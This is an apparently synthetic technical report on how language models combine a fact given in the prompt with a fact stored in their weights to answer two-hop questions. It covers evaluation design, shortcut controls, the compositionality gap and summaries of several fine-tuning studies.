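# Composing a fact given in the prompt with a fact stored in the weights

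## Two-hop questions, and where a model can find each fact

Answering a two-hop question requires two facts joined by a shared entity. For example, to answer "Who created Kevin's favorite programming language?", a person needs to know that Kevin's favorite programming language is Python and that Guido van Rossum created Python. Researchers use such questions to test whether large language models can combine pieces of information that they saw separately. Models often answer a question about each fact correctly but get the combined question wrong, a failure that researchers measure as the compositionality gap. How often this happens depends a good deal on where the two facts are. A model can take a fact from its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, or from its prompt, which is the text it reads before answering. It can also take one fact from each.

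The Kevin example used throughout this report comes from Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025), *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. The first hop is the fact that leads from Kevin, the entity named in the question, to Python. The second is the fact that leads from Python to the answer, Guido van Rossum. Python is the bridge entity, which joins the two facts and which the question describes but doesn't name. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, write each fact as a triplet of entity, relation and entity. The two facts here are (Kevin, favorite programming language, Python) and (Python, creator, Guido van Rossum). They treat each relation as a function with one value, so the answer is creator(favorite programming language(Kevin)). The inner function must return Python before the outer one can be applied.

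Any large collection of web text mentions who created Python, but Kevin is fictional, so a model can learn his tastes only if somebody trains it on them or writes them in the prompt.

### What happens in a single forward pass

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. It passes these lists up through a stack of layers. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied models including Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, and Llama 3 70B, which has 80. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) compares the numbers to a bank of sliders, where each setting marks how strongly some property is present. Every layer moves some of the sliders. A layer has two main parts. Its attention heads carry information from one token's position to another. Its feed-forward part (often called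 an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time.

At the top of the stack, the model turns the numbers at the last position into a probability for every possible next token. Running the layers once from bottom to top is called a forward pass. The model then adds a token to the text and runs another forward pass to get the next one.

Within one forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. If layer 20 computes that the language in question is Python, layer 10 cannot use that result because layer 10 has already run. The usual way to make a late result available to earlier layers is to output it as a token, which the next pass processes from the first layer on.

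A model can answer a two-hop question by latent composition or with a chain of thought. Latent composition means joining two facts without writing any intermediate step before the answer. The model has to select "Guido" in the forward pass that produces the first token of its answer, and later passes produce the rest of the name after that choice is made. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term, and also "implicit multi-hop reasoning". A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that the model writes out before it answers, such as "Kevin's favorite language is Python, and the creator of Python is...".

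### How a fact gets into the weights

During pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model predicts each next token in an enormous amount of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The model gradually learns to associate Python with its creator, Guido van Rossum, from many passages where that association helps it predict the next token, rather than from a record someone entered.

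*Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an earlier experiment that tracked this build-up by inserting fictional facts into the pretraining text. The model's knowledge of them grew through many small updates and faded unless the text repeated them. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that how often a fact occurs in the training text strongly predicts whether the model recalls it. A model is therefore very likely to recall who created a popular programming language, but much less likely to recall a fact from a single obscure document.

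Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a small, eight-layer model on invented biographies that gave each person a birthplace, an employer and four other attributes. The model first learned the general statistics, such as how common each birthplace was. Its performance then plateaued at the level of a model with no information about any individual, and the length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. During the plateau, the model developed the attention patterns needed for recall. It learned which attributes belonged to whom only afterwards.

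Zucchet and colleagues tested each person's attributes in sentence patterns that the model had not seen for that person, because a model can memorize a sentence without being able to use the fact it states. Whether a model learns a usable fact or only the sentence depends partly on the wording of the training text. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared training on one repeated statement with training on restatements, questions and implications of the same fact. Models trained on the repeated statement scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking, so their answers were often roughly but not exactly right. Varied examples cut the difference to 3 or 4 points. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), repeating the same text helped for about 20 exposures, after which performance fell sharply. Paraphrases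 kept performance rising to about 40 exposures, but only in models with at least 7 billion parameters.

A stored fact is one the model can recall from its weights without help from the prompt. A fact doesn't count as stored just because it appeared in the training data.

Recall itself takes several steps, which Beckmann illustrates with an idealized example. Given the words "Michael Jordan plays", an attention head brings information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". A feed-forward layer combines the two into a representation of the person. That representation triggers associations held in the weights, such as playing basketball, and another attention head carries the result to the last position, where the model predicts the next word. In the same account, given "The creator of Python is", feed-forward layers retrieve facts about Python at the position of that word, and attention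 then selects the creator because that is the fact needed to complete the sentence. In real models, the roles are less cleanly divided, since attention heads also hold some facts. *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* identifies "parametric heads" that store learned relationships between entities.

### How a fact in the prompt reaches the answer

A prompt fact is a fact written in the text the model reads before answering, whether a user, a document or a search tool supplied it. It changes no weights, and the model loses it when the conversation ends unless someone supplies it again. The model uses the fact through attention. An attention head scores every earlier token by how well it matches the current position, and copies information mostly from the highest-scoring tokens.

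In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) analyzed a very small model to see how attention can make two hops. The model had three layers with one attention head each. Every prompt held five two-hop chains of arbitrary symbols, and they reshuffled the symbols each time so the weights could not contain any of the answers. Skipping the feed-forward layers barely changed accuracy, so attention was making the two hops.

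We can illustrate the trained model's method by replacing the symbols with the Kevin facts. The prompt then contains the pairs "Kevin, Python" and "Python, van Rossum", and ends with the query "Kevin".

1. In the first layer, the second item of each pair copies the first. The position of "Python" in the first pair now also carries "Kevin", and the position of "van Rossum" carries "Python".
2. In the second layer, the query "Kevin" attends to the position that carries "Kevin" and copies "Python" from it.
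3. In the third layer, the query uses "Python" to find the position that carries "Python", and copies "van Rossum".

Each hop takes one layer, in addition to the layer that prepares the pairs. A large model reading ordinary English does much more than this. Guo and colleagues found that pretrained models tended to guess among the chains when the prompt held distracting ones, though a little fine-tuning (further training on a small, chosen dataset) moved them to the correct method. Large models do have heads that specialize in looking things up. *DySCO* (2026) finds them by scoring each head on how strongly it attends from the words of a question to the document that holds the answer, then keeping the top 1 or 2 percent.

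### The four arrangements

Each of the two facts can be in the prompt or in the weights, which gives four arrangements. In any of them, the model can answer immediately or after a chain of thought. The mixed condition covers the two middle rows of the table, where one hop is a prompt fact and the other is a stored fact.

| Where the facts are | What the model must do to answer at once | What it must do with a chain of thought |
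|---|---|---|
| Both stored | Recall Python from the mention of Kevin, then recall Python's creator, within one forward pass | Recall Python and write it; then recall the creator of the language it has just written |
| First hop in the prompt, second hop stored | Find Python in the prompt and recall its creator, within one forward pass | Copy Python from the prompt into its reasoning; then recall the creator |
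| Second hop in the prompt, first hop stored | Recall Python, then use it to find the right sentence in the prompt and copy the name, within one forward pass | Recall Python and write it; then look up Python in the prompt and copy the name |
| Both in the prompt | Find Python, then use it to find the creator, within one forward pass | Copy Python from the prompt; then copy the creator |

In the right-hand column, the two-hop question becomes two one-hop questions. As Balesni and colleagues point out, once the model has written "Python", it can start a new pass with that bridge entity as input. This is true whether or not a user can see the reasoning. Many current models write at length in a hidden section before they reply, so a test of the middle column has to prevent this. For example, *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models with reasoning switched off.

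The two mixed rows differ in where the model finds the answer. When the prompt gives Kevin's favorite language, the answer has to come from the weights. If recall works roughly as Beckmann describes, the model may retrieve Python's creator while processing the word "Python", before it reaches the question, and only need to fetch the result later. When the prompt gives Python's creator instead, the model has to select the answer from the text. The prompt must then include other languages and their creators, because otherwise the model could copy the only creator named without recalling anything about Kevin. The model must also recall that Kevin's favorite language is Python before it can tell which sentence applies, so the order of the steps is less flexible.

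Much everyday use falls in the row where the first hop is in the prompt. A user pastes in a contract or a lab report, or a search tool returns a page, and the question needs general knowledge that the document leaves out. *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2024) calls this the "complementary" case. In its example, the prompt gives Earth as the birthplace of an invented character, Z-man, and the question is about the shape of the planet he comes from.

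Two other designs are easy to confuse with the mixed condition. Detkov and colleagues have a condition in which information is available "both" in context and in memory, but there the prompt contains every fact in the chain and the weights also store every one, so no fact depends on a single source. Balesni and colleagues combined an invented fact about a person with a real fact about a programming language, but they had fine-tuned the invented fact into the weights, so their experiment belongs in the top row. A success there does not show what a model would do with the same fact in its prompt.

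The mixed condition is also relevant to misuse. Suppose a harmful chain of reasoning needs two facts, and a developer has kept one of them out of the weights through data filtering, which removes chosen material from the training data. Someone could still write the missing fact into the prompt, and the model might be able to combine it with the fact it has stored.

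## Setting up a fair comparison

A model may answer a two-hop question correctly when both facts are in its prompt but get it wrong when both are in its weights. It may be unable to combine stored facts, or it may never have learned one of them. A correct answer from the weights is also ambiguous, because the model may have seen the answer to the whole question during training instead of combining the facts. Before comparing scores, a researcher therefore has to test whether the model knows each fact separately, and remove the questions it can answer without the bridge entity.

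### Choosing the chains

The test starts with a list of chains, each made of two facts that share a bridge entity. Every relation should have one correct value; otherwise a grader cannot tell a wrong answer from an unexpected right one. Yang and colleagues (2024) used only facts with a single or clearly best-known answer, such as a person's mother. Detkov and colleagues built chains by moving at random between popular entities in Wikidata, a public database of facts, along 30 relations such as director, father and birth year.

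The four arrangements are easier to compare if every question uses the same bridge entity. We can make Python that entity by adding two facts to the Kevin example. The first is that Django, a popular framework for building websites, is written in Python, which most models will have learned in pretraining. The second comes from an invented timetable, which puts the course on Python in room 214.

| Where the facts are | Question | What the prompt states |
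|---|---|---|
| Both stored | Who created Django's programming language? | Neither fact |
| First hop in the prompt, second hop stored | Who created Kevin's favorite programming language? | Kevin's favorite programming language is Python |
| Second hop in the prompt, first hop stored | Which room hosts the course on Django's programming language? | Room 214 hosts the course on Python |
| Both in the prompt | Which room hosts the course on Kevin's favorite programming language? | Both of the invented facts |

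The two questions about Python's creator need the same stored second hop, so a difference between their scores should come from the source of the first hop. A creator question and a room question are harder to compare, because a name and a number may not be equally easy to produce. Writing a false creator of Python in the prompt would test a different problem, which is how the model resolves a conflict between the prompt and its memory.

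A researcher who can run only one mixed arrangement has to choose which hop to put in the prompt. Putting the first hop there is closer to everyday use, and inventing a person is an easy way to get a fact that isn't in the weights. Putting the second hop there is the stricter test, because the model must recall the bridge entity before it can find the answer.

The stored hop can be a natural fact that the model learned in pretraining or a synthetic fact that the researcher invents and teaches by fine-tuning. With synthetic facts, the researcher knows exactly what the model was trained on. If no training document linked Kevin to van Rossum, a model that reliably names van Rossum must have used Python as the intermediate step.

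However, fine-tuning may produce facts that the model can recite but not use as it uses ordinary knowledge. Balesni and colleagues call the result a spurious failure. Their models could not combine two synthetic facts without a chain of thought, but could sometimes combine a synthetic fact with a natural one. If they had tested only synthetic pairs, they might have concluded that models cannot do latent composition. They wrote each question and answer in that experiment in 30 ways to make the taught facts more like ordinary knowledge. The mixed condition can avoid the problem because the prompt fact needs no training and the stored fact can be natural.

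A fair comparison must control for subject matter as carefully as for the source of the facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, gave models tasks that ranged from translating a word's antonym to finding the birth year of a film's director. Depending on the task, a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters failed in 20% to 100% of the cases where it could do each step separately. If one arrangement had more of the easy tasks, it would score higher for that reason alone.

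### Checking each fact alone

Before asking a model who created Django's programming language, the researcher asks it which language Django uses and who created Python. Detkov and colleagues tested every stored fact with a question like this, and dropped a chain for any model that missed any of the stored facts in it. A model can answer correctly by luck when there are only a few plausible answers, so it helps to ask each question in two or three wordings.

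Testing with new wordings matters even more for synthetic facts. Balesni and colleagues tested single facts with the same questions used in training, so a model could pass by memorizing sentences. Their models' ability to combine the facts when allowed a chain of thought is better evidence that the models had learned them.

The researcher should also use the same reasoning setting for the single questions as for the two-hop question. Reasoning can help a model recall a fact even when the question has no steps to work through, as with "Who created Python?". In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that models with reasoning enabled could recall single facts that were otherwise effectively out of reach. If the single questions allow reasoning and the two-hop question does not, some failures to recall a fact will look like failures to combine two facts.

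A prompt fact needs the opposite check. Without the prompt, the model should do no better than a guess when asked for Kevin's favorite language. Python is so popular that a model may guess it even for an invented person, and it will be right whenever the researcher has assigned Kevin that language. Assigning the languages at random, and equally often, keeps such guesses from inflating the score. The researcher then asks the same question with the prompt in place. If the model cannot find Kevin's language there, its failure on the two-hop question is not evidence about its ability to compose facts.

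Invented names are a convenient way to make prompt facts unfamiliar. *SynthWorlds* (2025) pairs documents and tasks about real entities with parallel versions about invented ones, so the difference in scores measures how much stored knowledge helps. *MemoReason* (2026) takes a similar approach with Wikipedia excerpts, and its questions cover arithmetic, dates and other inferences as well as simple lookup. Real names make the text more natural, but they let a model answer partly from memory.

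In the mixed condition, a researcher can invent only some of the names. Kevin and the room number can be fictional, but Python has to keep its real name because a model cannot recall who created a made-up language.

### Excluding shortcuts

A model can know both facts and answer the two-hop question correctly without combining them. Many web pages about Django probably also mention Guido van Rossum, so a model trained on them could associate the two names directly and answer correctly without using the link through Python. This is most likely when both facts are stored in the weights, because only then are the question's entity and the answer both from the real world. If such chains stay in the test, stored facts will look easier to combine than they are, and the advantage of having facts in the prompt will look too small. Researchers would probably have to leave Django out of the test, although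 it is useful for explaining the arrangements.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) make the most thorough attempt to remove such cases. One of their example questions is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. A model could answer correctly because it has often read "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" in the same passage, or because the United States is a good guess for many questions about countries.

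Their controls address both routes. They excluded questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in training. They also chose relations and facts that make the answer harder to guess, and removed the remaining cases where a model might guess it or get it from a partial match. On the resulting dataset, SOCRATES, the best models scored 80% on the paper's measure of latent composition when the bridge entity was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. So shortcuts do not explain all the earlier successes. Because the difference is so large, an average over all questions depends heavily on how many have a country as the bridge entity.

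Researchers have several cheaper controls:

- **Check for direct links.** Detkov and colleagues removed any chain in which Wikidata directly linked two entities that were not neighbors in the chain. They also removed chains where a later entity appeared in the name of an earlier one, as "Oxford" does in "University of Oxford".
- **Leave out part of the question.** Following Biran and colleagues, Balesni and colleagues asked questions without the starting entity or without the first relation. If a model can say who created "the programming language" when the question does not mention Django, its answer to the full question is weak evidence of composition.
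- **Combine facts that people rarely put together.** *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* has a question about the element whose atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86 and element 86 is radon, but few documents would have a reason to mention both.
- **Change one fact and see whether the answer changes.** In 2024, Yang and colleagues swapped "Superstition" for "Thriller" in their questions to test whether a model's internal recall of Stevie Wonder, the singer of "Superstition", depended on the song. In the mixed condition, a researcher can change Kevin's favorite language from Python to Ruby. A model that uses the prompt should then name Yukihiro Matsumoto, who created Ruby.

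None of these controls is complete. Balesni and colleagues point out that searching a whole pretraining corpus for a two-hop answer is very difficult, and that outsiders usually have no access to the corpus. Looking inside the model is also inconclusive. When Khandelwal and Pavlick studied correct answers about the birth years of film directors, they found no readable trace of the director in the layers before the answer. A shortcut would look like this, but their main method could also have missed the director, because it detects a name only when the model represents it in roughly the form it uses for output.

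Strict filtering also leaves facts that are more obscure, because famous people and places appear alongside so many other things in training data that removing pairs that might have appeared together excludes many of them. If the model recalls the remaining facts less reliably, the filter may lower its score for a reason unrelated to composition. The single-fact checks limit this effect, though a model can pass them even when its recall of a fact is weak.

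### Writing the prompt

Decoy facts keep the model from copying the only possible answer in the prompt. When both facts were in the prompt, Balesni and colleagues added ten other chains and reshuffled all the facts for each question. Detkov and colleagues used sixteen decoy chains with the same relations as the real one. A prompt about Kevin would likewise give the favorite languages of ten or more other people, and a timetable would list rooms for ten or more other courses. The decoys should lead to different answers, because if Kevin's neighbor also likes Python, a model that reads the wrong line will still name van Rossum.

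The wording of a question can also reveal the answer. *User as Engram* (2026) describes a test of facts that researchers inserted into a model's memory, such as "my doctor is Patel" and "Patel works at Globex". The test had 63 pairs of facts, and about half of the questions ended in the same words as the second fact. The model did well on those, but scored near chance when it had to connect the two facts. A fact in the prompt could have the same effect, so at least some questions should express the relation in different words from the prompt.

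Finally, the prompts should be about the same length in every arrangement. When both facts are stored in the weights, the researcher can pad the prompt with unrelated facts. Otherwise the prompt would be a page long in one arrangement and a single line in another.

### Forbidding or allowing a chain of thought

The researcher runs every question twice, once with instructions to reply with the answer alone and once with instructions to work step by step. Instructions alone do not guarantee an immediate answer. A model that replies "Python, so van Rossum" has written the bridge entity and should not get credit for latent composition. Balesni and colleagues checked for this in their fine-tuning experiments. For the open models, they also allowed only tokens that belonged to a valid answer, so the models could not write out any reasoning.

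Hidden reasoning is harder to prevent, so Balesni and colleagues excluded OpenAI's o-series. With an open model, the researcher can turn reasoning off, as Detkov and colleagues did. With a closed model, the researcher can do the same if the provider offers that setting, and then compare the reported output token count with the length of the visible reply. If a two-word answer used 300 tokens, the model did not answer at once. If the provider offers no such setting, the safest choice is to report that model only in the results with a chain of thought.

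Gekhman and colleagues found that models use generated tokens for extra computation that does not depend on what the tokens mean. An empty opening such as "That's a great question" could therefore give the model more forward passes to find the bridge entity before it answers, so the researcher should discard replies that begin this way.

Gekhman and colleagues also found that models recall a fact more easily after generating related facts. So a chain of thought can improve results by aiding recall as well as by making composition easier. Repeating the single-fact checks with a chain of thought helps separate the two effects.

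### Scoring against chance

The simplest way to score an answer is to compare it with the expected text, as Khandelwal and Pavlick did. Exact matching takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it marks "van Rossum" wrong if the expected answer is "Guido van Rossum". For questions about real entities, Balesni and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether a reply contained the right content. A model judge accepts harmless variations but can make mistakes, so someone should check a sample by hand.

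The score then needs a chance baseline, which differs between arrangements. A model that picks at random from eleven rooms in the prompt will be right about 9% of the time. When the answer is a creator, always guessing the most common one on the list beats picking at random. If van Rossum is the answer to 20 of 200 questions, always naming him scores 10%. A baseline that works in every arrangement comes from shuffling the correct answers among the questions, scoring the model's replies against the shuffled list, and averaging over many shuffles.

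Balesni and colleagues applied the same idea to loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives an answer. A lower loss means a more probable answer. They compared the loss on correct answers with the loss on answers drawn at random from other test questions. Suppose a model gives the correct creator a probability of 10% and a randomly chosen creator 2%. The losses are about 2.3 and 3.9, so the model has some information about the right answer. Its accuracy could still be zero if it always gives some wrong name a higher probability, such as 30%.

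In one of Balesni and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, accuracy was at chance while the loss on correct answers was still better than the shuffled baseline. Loss is therefore the more sensitive measure, but computing it requires the model's probabilities, which they could get only for their open models. Accuracy is easier to interpret for judging whether a user would get the right answer.

### The compositionality gap

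The compositionality gap is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong among those whose two single facts it gets right:

**Compositionality gap = W / K**

K is the number of chains for which the model answers both single questions correctly, and W is the number of those chains for which it answers the two-hop question incorrectly. The gap, W/K, is 0% if the model combines every pair of known facts and 100% if it combines none. A prompt fact counts as known if the model can answer the single question about it with the prompt in place.

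Some papers instead divide W by all the chains in the test. Khandelwal and Pavlick define the gap this way in their text but plot the version that divides by K, which they call the relative gap. The choice matters because dividing by every chain would give a model that knew no facts a gap of zero. On four of their tasks, the relative gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest, with no improvement between the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter models.

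The gap was smaller for reasoning models than for non-reasoning models of the same generation. It was 18% for o4-mini and 49% for GPT-4o, and 31% for DeepSeek-R1 and 41% for DeepSeek-V3. The reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering, so their figures do not measure latent composition.

### An illustrative example with 200 chains

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher builds 200 chains like the one through Python and makes four versions of each. When tested on single facts, the model correctly recalls the stored first hop in 180 chains, the stored second hop in 100, and both in 90. It answers every question about a single prompt fact correctly. The researcher then asks the two-hop questions and requires an immediate answer.

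| Where the facts are | Chains with both single facts right (K) | Two-hop answers right among these | Compositionality gap | Share wrong if all 200 chains stay in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stored | 90 | 27 | 70% | 86.5% |
| First hop in the prompt, second hop stored | 100 | 70 | 30% | 65% |
| Second hop in the prompt, first hop stored | 180 | 90 | 50% | 55% |
| Both in the prompt | 200 | 190 | 5% | 5% |

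The last column assumes that the model never guesses correctly when it lacks a fact. If the researcher keeps chains whose stored fact the model doesn't know, the model seems to do better with the second hop in the prompt (55% wrong) than with the first (65% wrong). Removing those chains reverses the result, leaving a gap of 50% with the second hop in the prompt and 30% with the first. The model did not know the second hop in half the chains, which raises its error rate only when that hop must come from the weights.

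The same mistake makes combining two stored facts look harder than it is. The model gets 173 of those 200 questions wrong, but for 110 of them it lacked one or both facts. Only the other 63 are failures to combine facts it had.

Shortcuts distort the result in the opposite direction. Suppose 12 of the 27 correct answers from stored facts stay correct when the researcher removes the starting entity from the question. Without those 12 chains, the model has 15 correct answers out of 78, and the gap rises from 70% to 81%.

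The arrangements still use different sets of chains, and the 90 in which the model knows both stored facts may involve more familiar entities than the rest. The researcher can check whether this affects the results by comparing all four arrangements on those 90 alone. If the model gets 66 of them right with the first hop in the prompt and 51 right with the second, the gaps are 27% and 43%, so the ranking holds but the difference shrinks from 20 points to about 17. With 90 chains, each gap has a 95% margin of error of roughly 10 points, so a much smaller difference could easily be due to chance.

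## Testing two facts learned in separate documents

"The Two-Hop Curse" (Balesni et al., 2024) first reported that models could not combine two synthetic facts without a chain of thought. The current version, from November 2025, still includes the experiment. Llama 3 8B, one of the models tested, did better when the two facts appeared in the same training document or when one of them was natural. Comparing these cases with other studies gives some idea of when a model can use a stored fact in latent composition.

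### Two invented facts

Balesni and colleagues invented 693 chains, each made of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's birth city. In one chain, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The question is which city Russ's spouse was born in, so Hay is the bridge entity. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on these facts.

For 450 of the chains, the training data contained both single facts and the two-hop question, answered once immediately and once with a chain of thought. These demonstrations gave the models a chance to learn how to join the facts. For the other 243 chains, the training data contained only the two single facts, in separate documents, and the researchers saved the two-hop questions for the test. With the 30 wordings of each question and answer, the number of training examples was

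**450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 68,580**

All four models recalled the individual facts and could usually answer the 243 held-out questions with a chain of thought. GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which may have been a side effect of OpenAI's fine-tuning service. All four were at chance when they had to answer immediately. For the two open models, Llama and Qwen, the loss on correct answers was also about the same as the shuffled baseline, so even their probabilities did not favor the right city.

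The demonstrations made no difference to immediate answers. When the researchers removed the chain-of-thought examples, Llama got worse at reasoning in writing, but its immediate answers stayed at chance. They were also at chance after training on single facts alone. Controlling where the model stored the facts did not help, nor did training it to represent the bridge entity internally.

A model could have learned a general method from the 450 demonstrations, finding the spouse and then the spouse's city, or it could have memorized the 450 answers. Memorizing was easy because each spouse appeared in only one two-hop fact. Balesni and colleagues list this as a limitation. They cite earlier work in which the ratio of two-hop facts to single facts affected whether a model learned to compose or to memorize, but they did not vary that ratio.

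### Two invented facts in one document

In another experiment, Balesni and colleagues used the same chains but put both facts of each chain in the same training document, with the spouse always before the birth city. They chose this order because of the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" cannot answer questions that start from B. After this training, Llama 3 8B answered some of the held-out two-hop questions immediately.

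The model may have done so without composing the two facts. If a document mentions Russ and then Showing, training makes Showing more probable after Russ, whatever comes between them. Balesni and colleagues suggest this direct link as a possible explanation. It would be the same kind of shortcut as a link between Django and Guido van Rossum learned from pages that mention both.

They also tried separating the two facts with other text. Sentences about the couple's heights and climbing trips made little difference. Facts about three other couples lowered accuracy but left it above chance, and facts about ten other couples reduced it to chance. Even then, the model gave the correct city a higher probability than a random city.

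This is weak evidence of composition, because the baseline was a random city from anywhere in the test. With three other couples in the document, a model that had learned only which people and cities appeared in the same document could pick one of the four cities at random and be right about 25% of the time. A better baseline would draw its random cities from the same document.

### An invented fact and a natural one

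The clearest success came when the first hop was invented and the second was natural. Balesni and colleagues wrote 17 small datasets, each with about 20 facts linking invented people to real entities. In one, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on one dataset at a time, without any two-hop examples, and then asked two-hop questions whose second fact should already have been stored in its weights, such as who created Scala (Martin Odersky) or when it came out. The 17 datasets gave 63 question types.

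On average, the model got more than 99% of the invented facts right, about 65% of the natural facts, and about 20% of the two-hop questions when it answered immediately. Because Nadia is invented, the model must have reached the answer through Scala.

The 20% accuracy understates how often the model combined facts it knew. Out of 100 two-hop questions, it knew both facts for about 65. If all 20 of its correct answers came from those 65, it answered about 31% of them correctly, a compositionality gap of about 69%. This assumes that the model never guessed correctly when it didn't know the natural fact. If it guessed 10% of the other 35 correctly, only 16.5 of its correct answers came from facts it knew, and the share falls to about 25%. The calculation also treats averages over very different kinds of question as if they came from a single test, although accuracy varied a lot between kinds.

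The models may have guessed some answers from people's names. One of the 17 datasets concerned countries of birth, and the paper's example pairs Nadia Hassan-Virtanen with Finland. Virtanen is a common Finnish surname, so a model could guess Finland without any training on Nadia. The surname wouldn't help it guess her favorite programming language, so this could inflate the results for some datasets but would not explain the result as a whole. Asking the two-hop questions before fine-tuning would show how large the effect is.

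This success is surprising after the complete failure with two invented facts. If fine-tuning stored facts in a form the model could not compose, one such fact should have been enough to cause failure. The experiments also differed in their training settings. In the successful one, the model saw each fact in a single wording, for 20 passes over the data, with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) less than a tenth of that in the earlier experiment. Balesni and colleagues report that in preliminary tests, the learning rate, the number of passes and the use of paraphrases did not explain the difference in results.

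They do not mention testing whether the number of facts affects the result. The failed experiment taught the model 1,386 single facts, while each successful one taught it about 20. A model that learns many facts at once might store each of them in a less usable way.

### A new fact as the first or the second hop

Balesni and colleagues adapted their design from Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), but always put the invented fact in the first hop. In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng and colleagues tried both positions. They paired 20 invented people with 20 real cities and fine-tuned OLMo-7b, an open model with 32 layers.

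For the first hop, researchers taught the model where each person lived, such as Tokyo, and asked what language people speak in that person's city. For the second hop, they taught it who was mayor of each city and asked for the mayor of the city with a famous landmark, such as the Senso-ji Temple in Tokyo. The model had to recall the landmark's city from pretraining and then use the new fact.

They ranked the 20 possible answers by the probability the model gave each one, counting from zero, and scored the model by the correct answer's mean rank. A mean rank of 0 means the correct answer always came first, and random ordering gives 9.5. They also repeated the training with some layers frozen, so the model could store the new facts only in the remaining layers.

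| Layers that fine-tuning could change | Mean rank, new fact in the first hop | Mean rank, new fact in the second hop |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| Only the first 24 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| Only the last 8 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| None | 9.25 | 9.50 |

When all layers were trained, the model could use a new fact in either hop, but it did so more reliably in the first. The frozen-layer results fit the order of computation in a forward pass, since only later layers can use the result of the first hop.

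The model recalled the new facts perfectly in the first three rows of the table, so a model can pass the single-fact checks even if it stored a fact only in layers where one of the two hops cannot use it.

These results look much better than the 20% accuracy in the experiment with Nadia, but the tests are hard to compare. Choosing among 20 languages is easier than producing an answer freely. A mean rank of 1.8 also doesn't determine accuracy, because the model could be right on most questions and far off on a few, or it could often rank the correct name second or third.

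The effect was also sensitive to the learning rate. At a higher rate, OLMo still learned the facts but did much worse on the two-hop questions. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B could all use a new fact in the first hop at some learning rates, but were weaker when it was in the second. A researcher who tried only one learning rate could easily have concluded that one of these models could not compose the facts.

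### Training on two-hop statements

Karmim and colleagues asked whether a model would learn latent composition if its pretraining text contained two-hop statements. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six attributes, including a birth city and an employer, and named one friend and one enemy. For example, in the two-hop question "Where was Marcus Halloway's friend born?", the bridge entity is the friend, Delia Crane.

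They divided the people into two halves of 50,000 and chose each person's friend and enemy from that person's own half. The model read ordinary biographies of all 100,000 people. It also read extra text about the people in one half, the exposed people, in one of nine formats. Eight of these formats stated two-hop facts, as sentences or as structured records, with or without the name of the bridge entity. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about three quarters of the exposed people and tested it on the remaining quarter and on the unexposed half.

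| Extra text about exposed people | Example | Two-hop accuracy, exposed people | Two-hop accuracy, unexposed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that name the friend | Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford | 2% | 2% |
| Sentences that leave out the name | Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford | 54% | 1% |
| Records that name the friend | Marcus Halloway; friend: Delia Crane; birth city: Ashford | 2% | 2% |
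| Records that leave out the name | Marcus Halloway; friend's birth city: Ashford | 71% | 1% |
| All four together | | 76% | 1% |

Without any extra text, the model correctly answered 97% of the single questions about unexposed people and about 1% of the two-hop questions. The other formats followed the pattern in the table. A Llama-style model of the same size reached 78% for exposed people and at most 2% for unexposed people. Accuracy on three-hop questions never exceeded chance in any format, even for exposed people.

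Karmim and colleagues conclude that exposure to composed statements in pretraining is necessary for latent composition. However, the 76% may mostly measure recall, because a composed statement such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" already contains the answer to the question of where his friend was born. The researchers kept the test questions out of fine-tuning but drew the extra pretraining text from the whole exposed half, including the people in the test.

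The amount of text also suggests that the training data contained the answers. Adding sentences without the friend's name increased the distinct training text from 60 million to about 130 million tokens. There are 800,000 two-hop questions about exposed people, so this added about 87 tokens per question. The example sentence is about a dozen tokens long, so the added text was enough to state every answer several times.

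Another result suggests the same thing. After training on all four formats, the model could name an exposed person's friend or enemy only 60% of the time, yet it answered 76% of the two-hop questions about exposed people. If both figures describe the same model, it answered at least 16% of the questions correctly without being able to name the bridge entity. This calculation is tentative because the paper's tables are not entirely consistent, and another one puts accuracy on single questions at 99%. But it fits the paper's suggestion that the extra text taught the model associations about particular people rather than a reusable method of composition.

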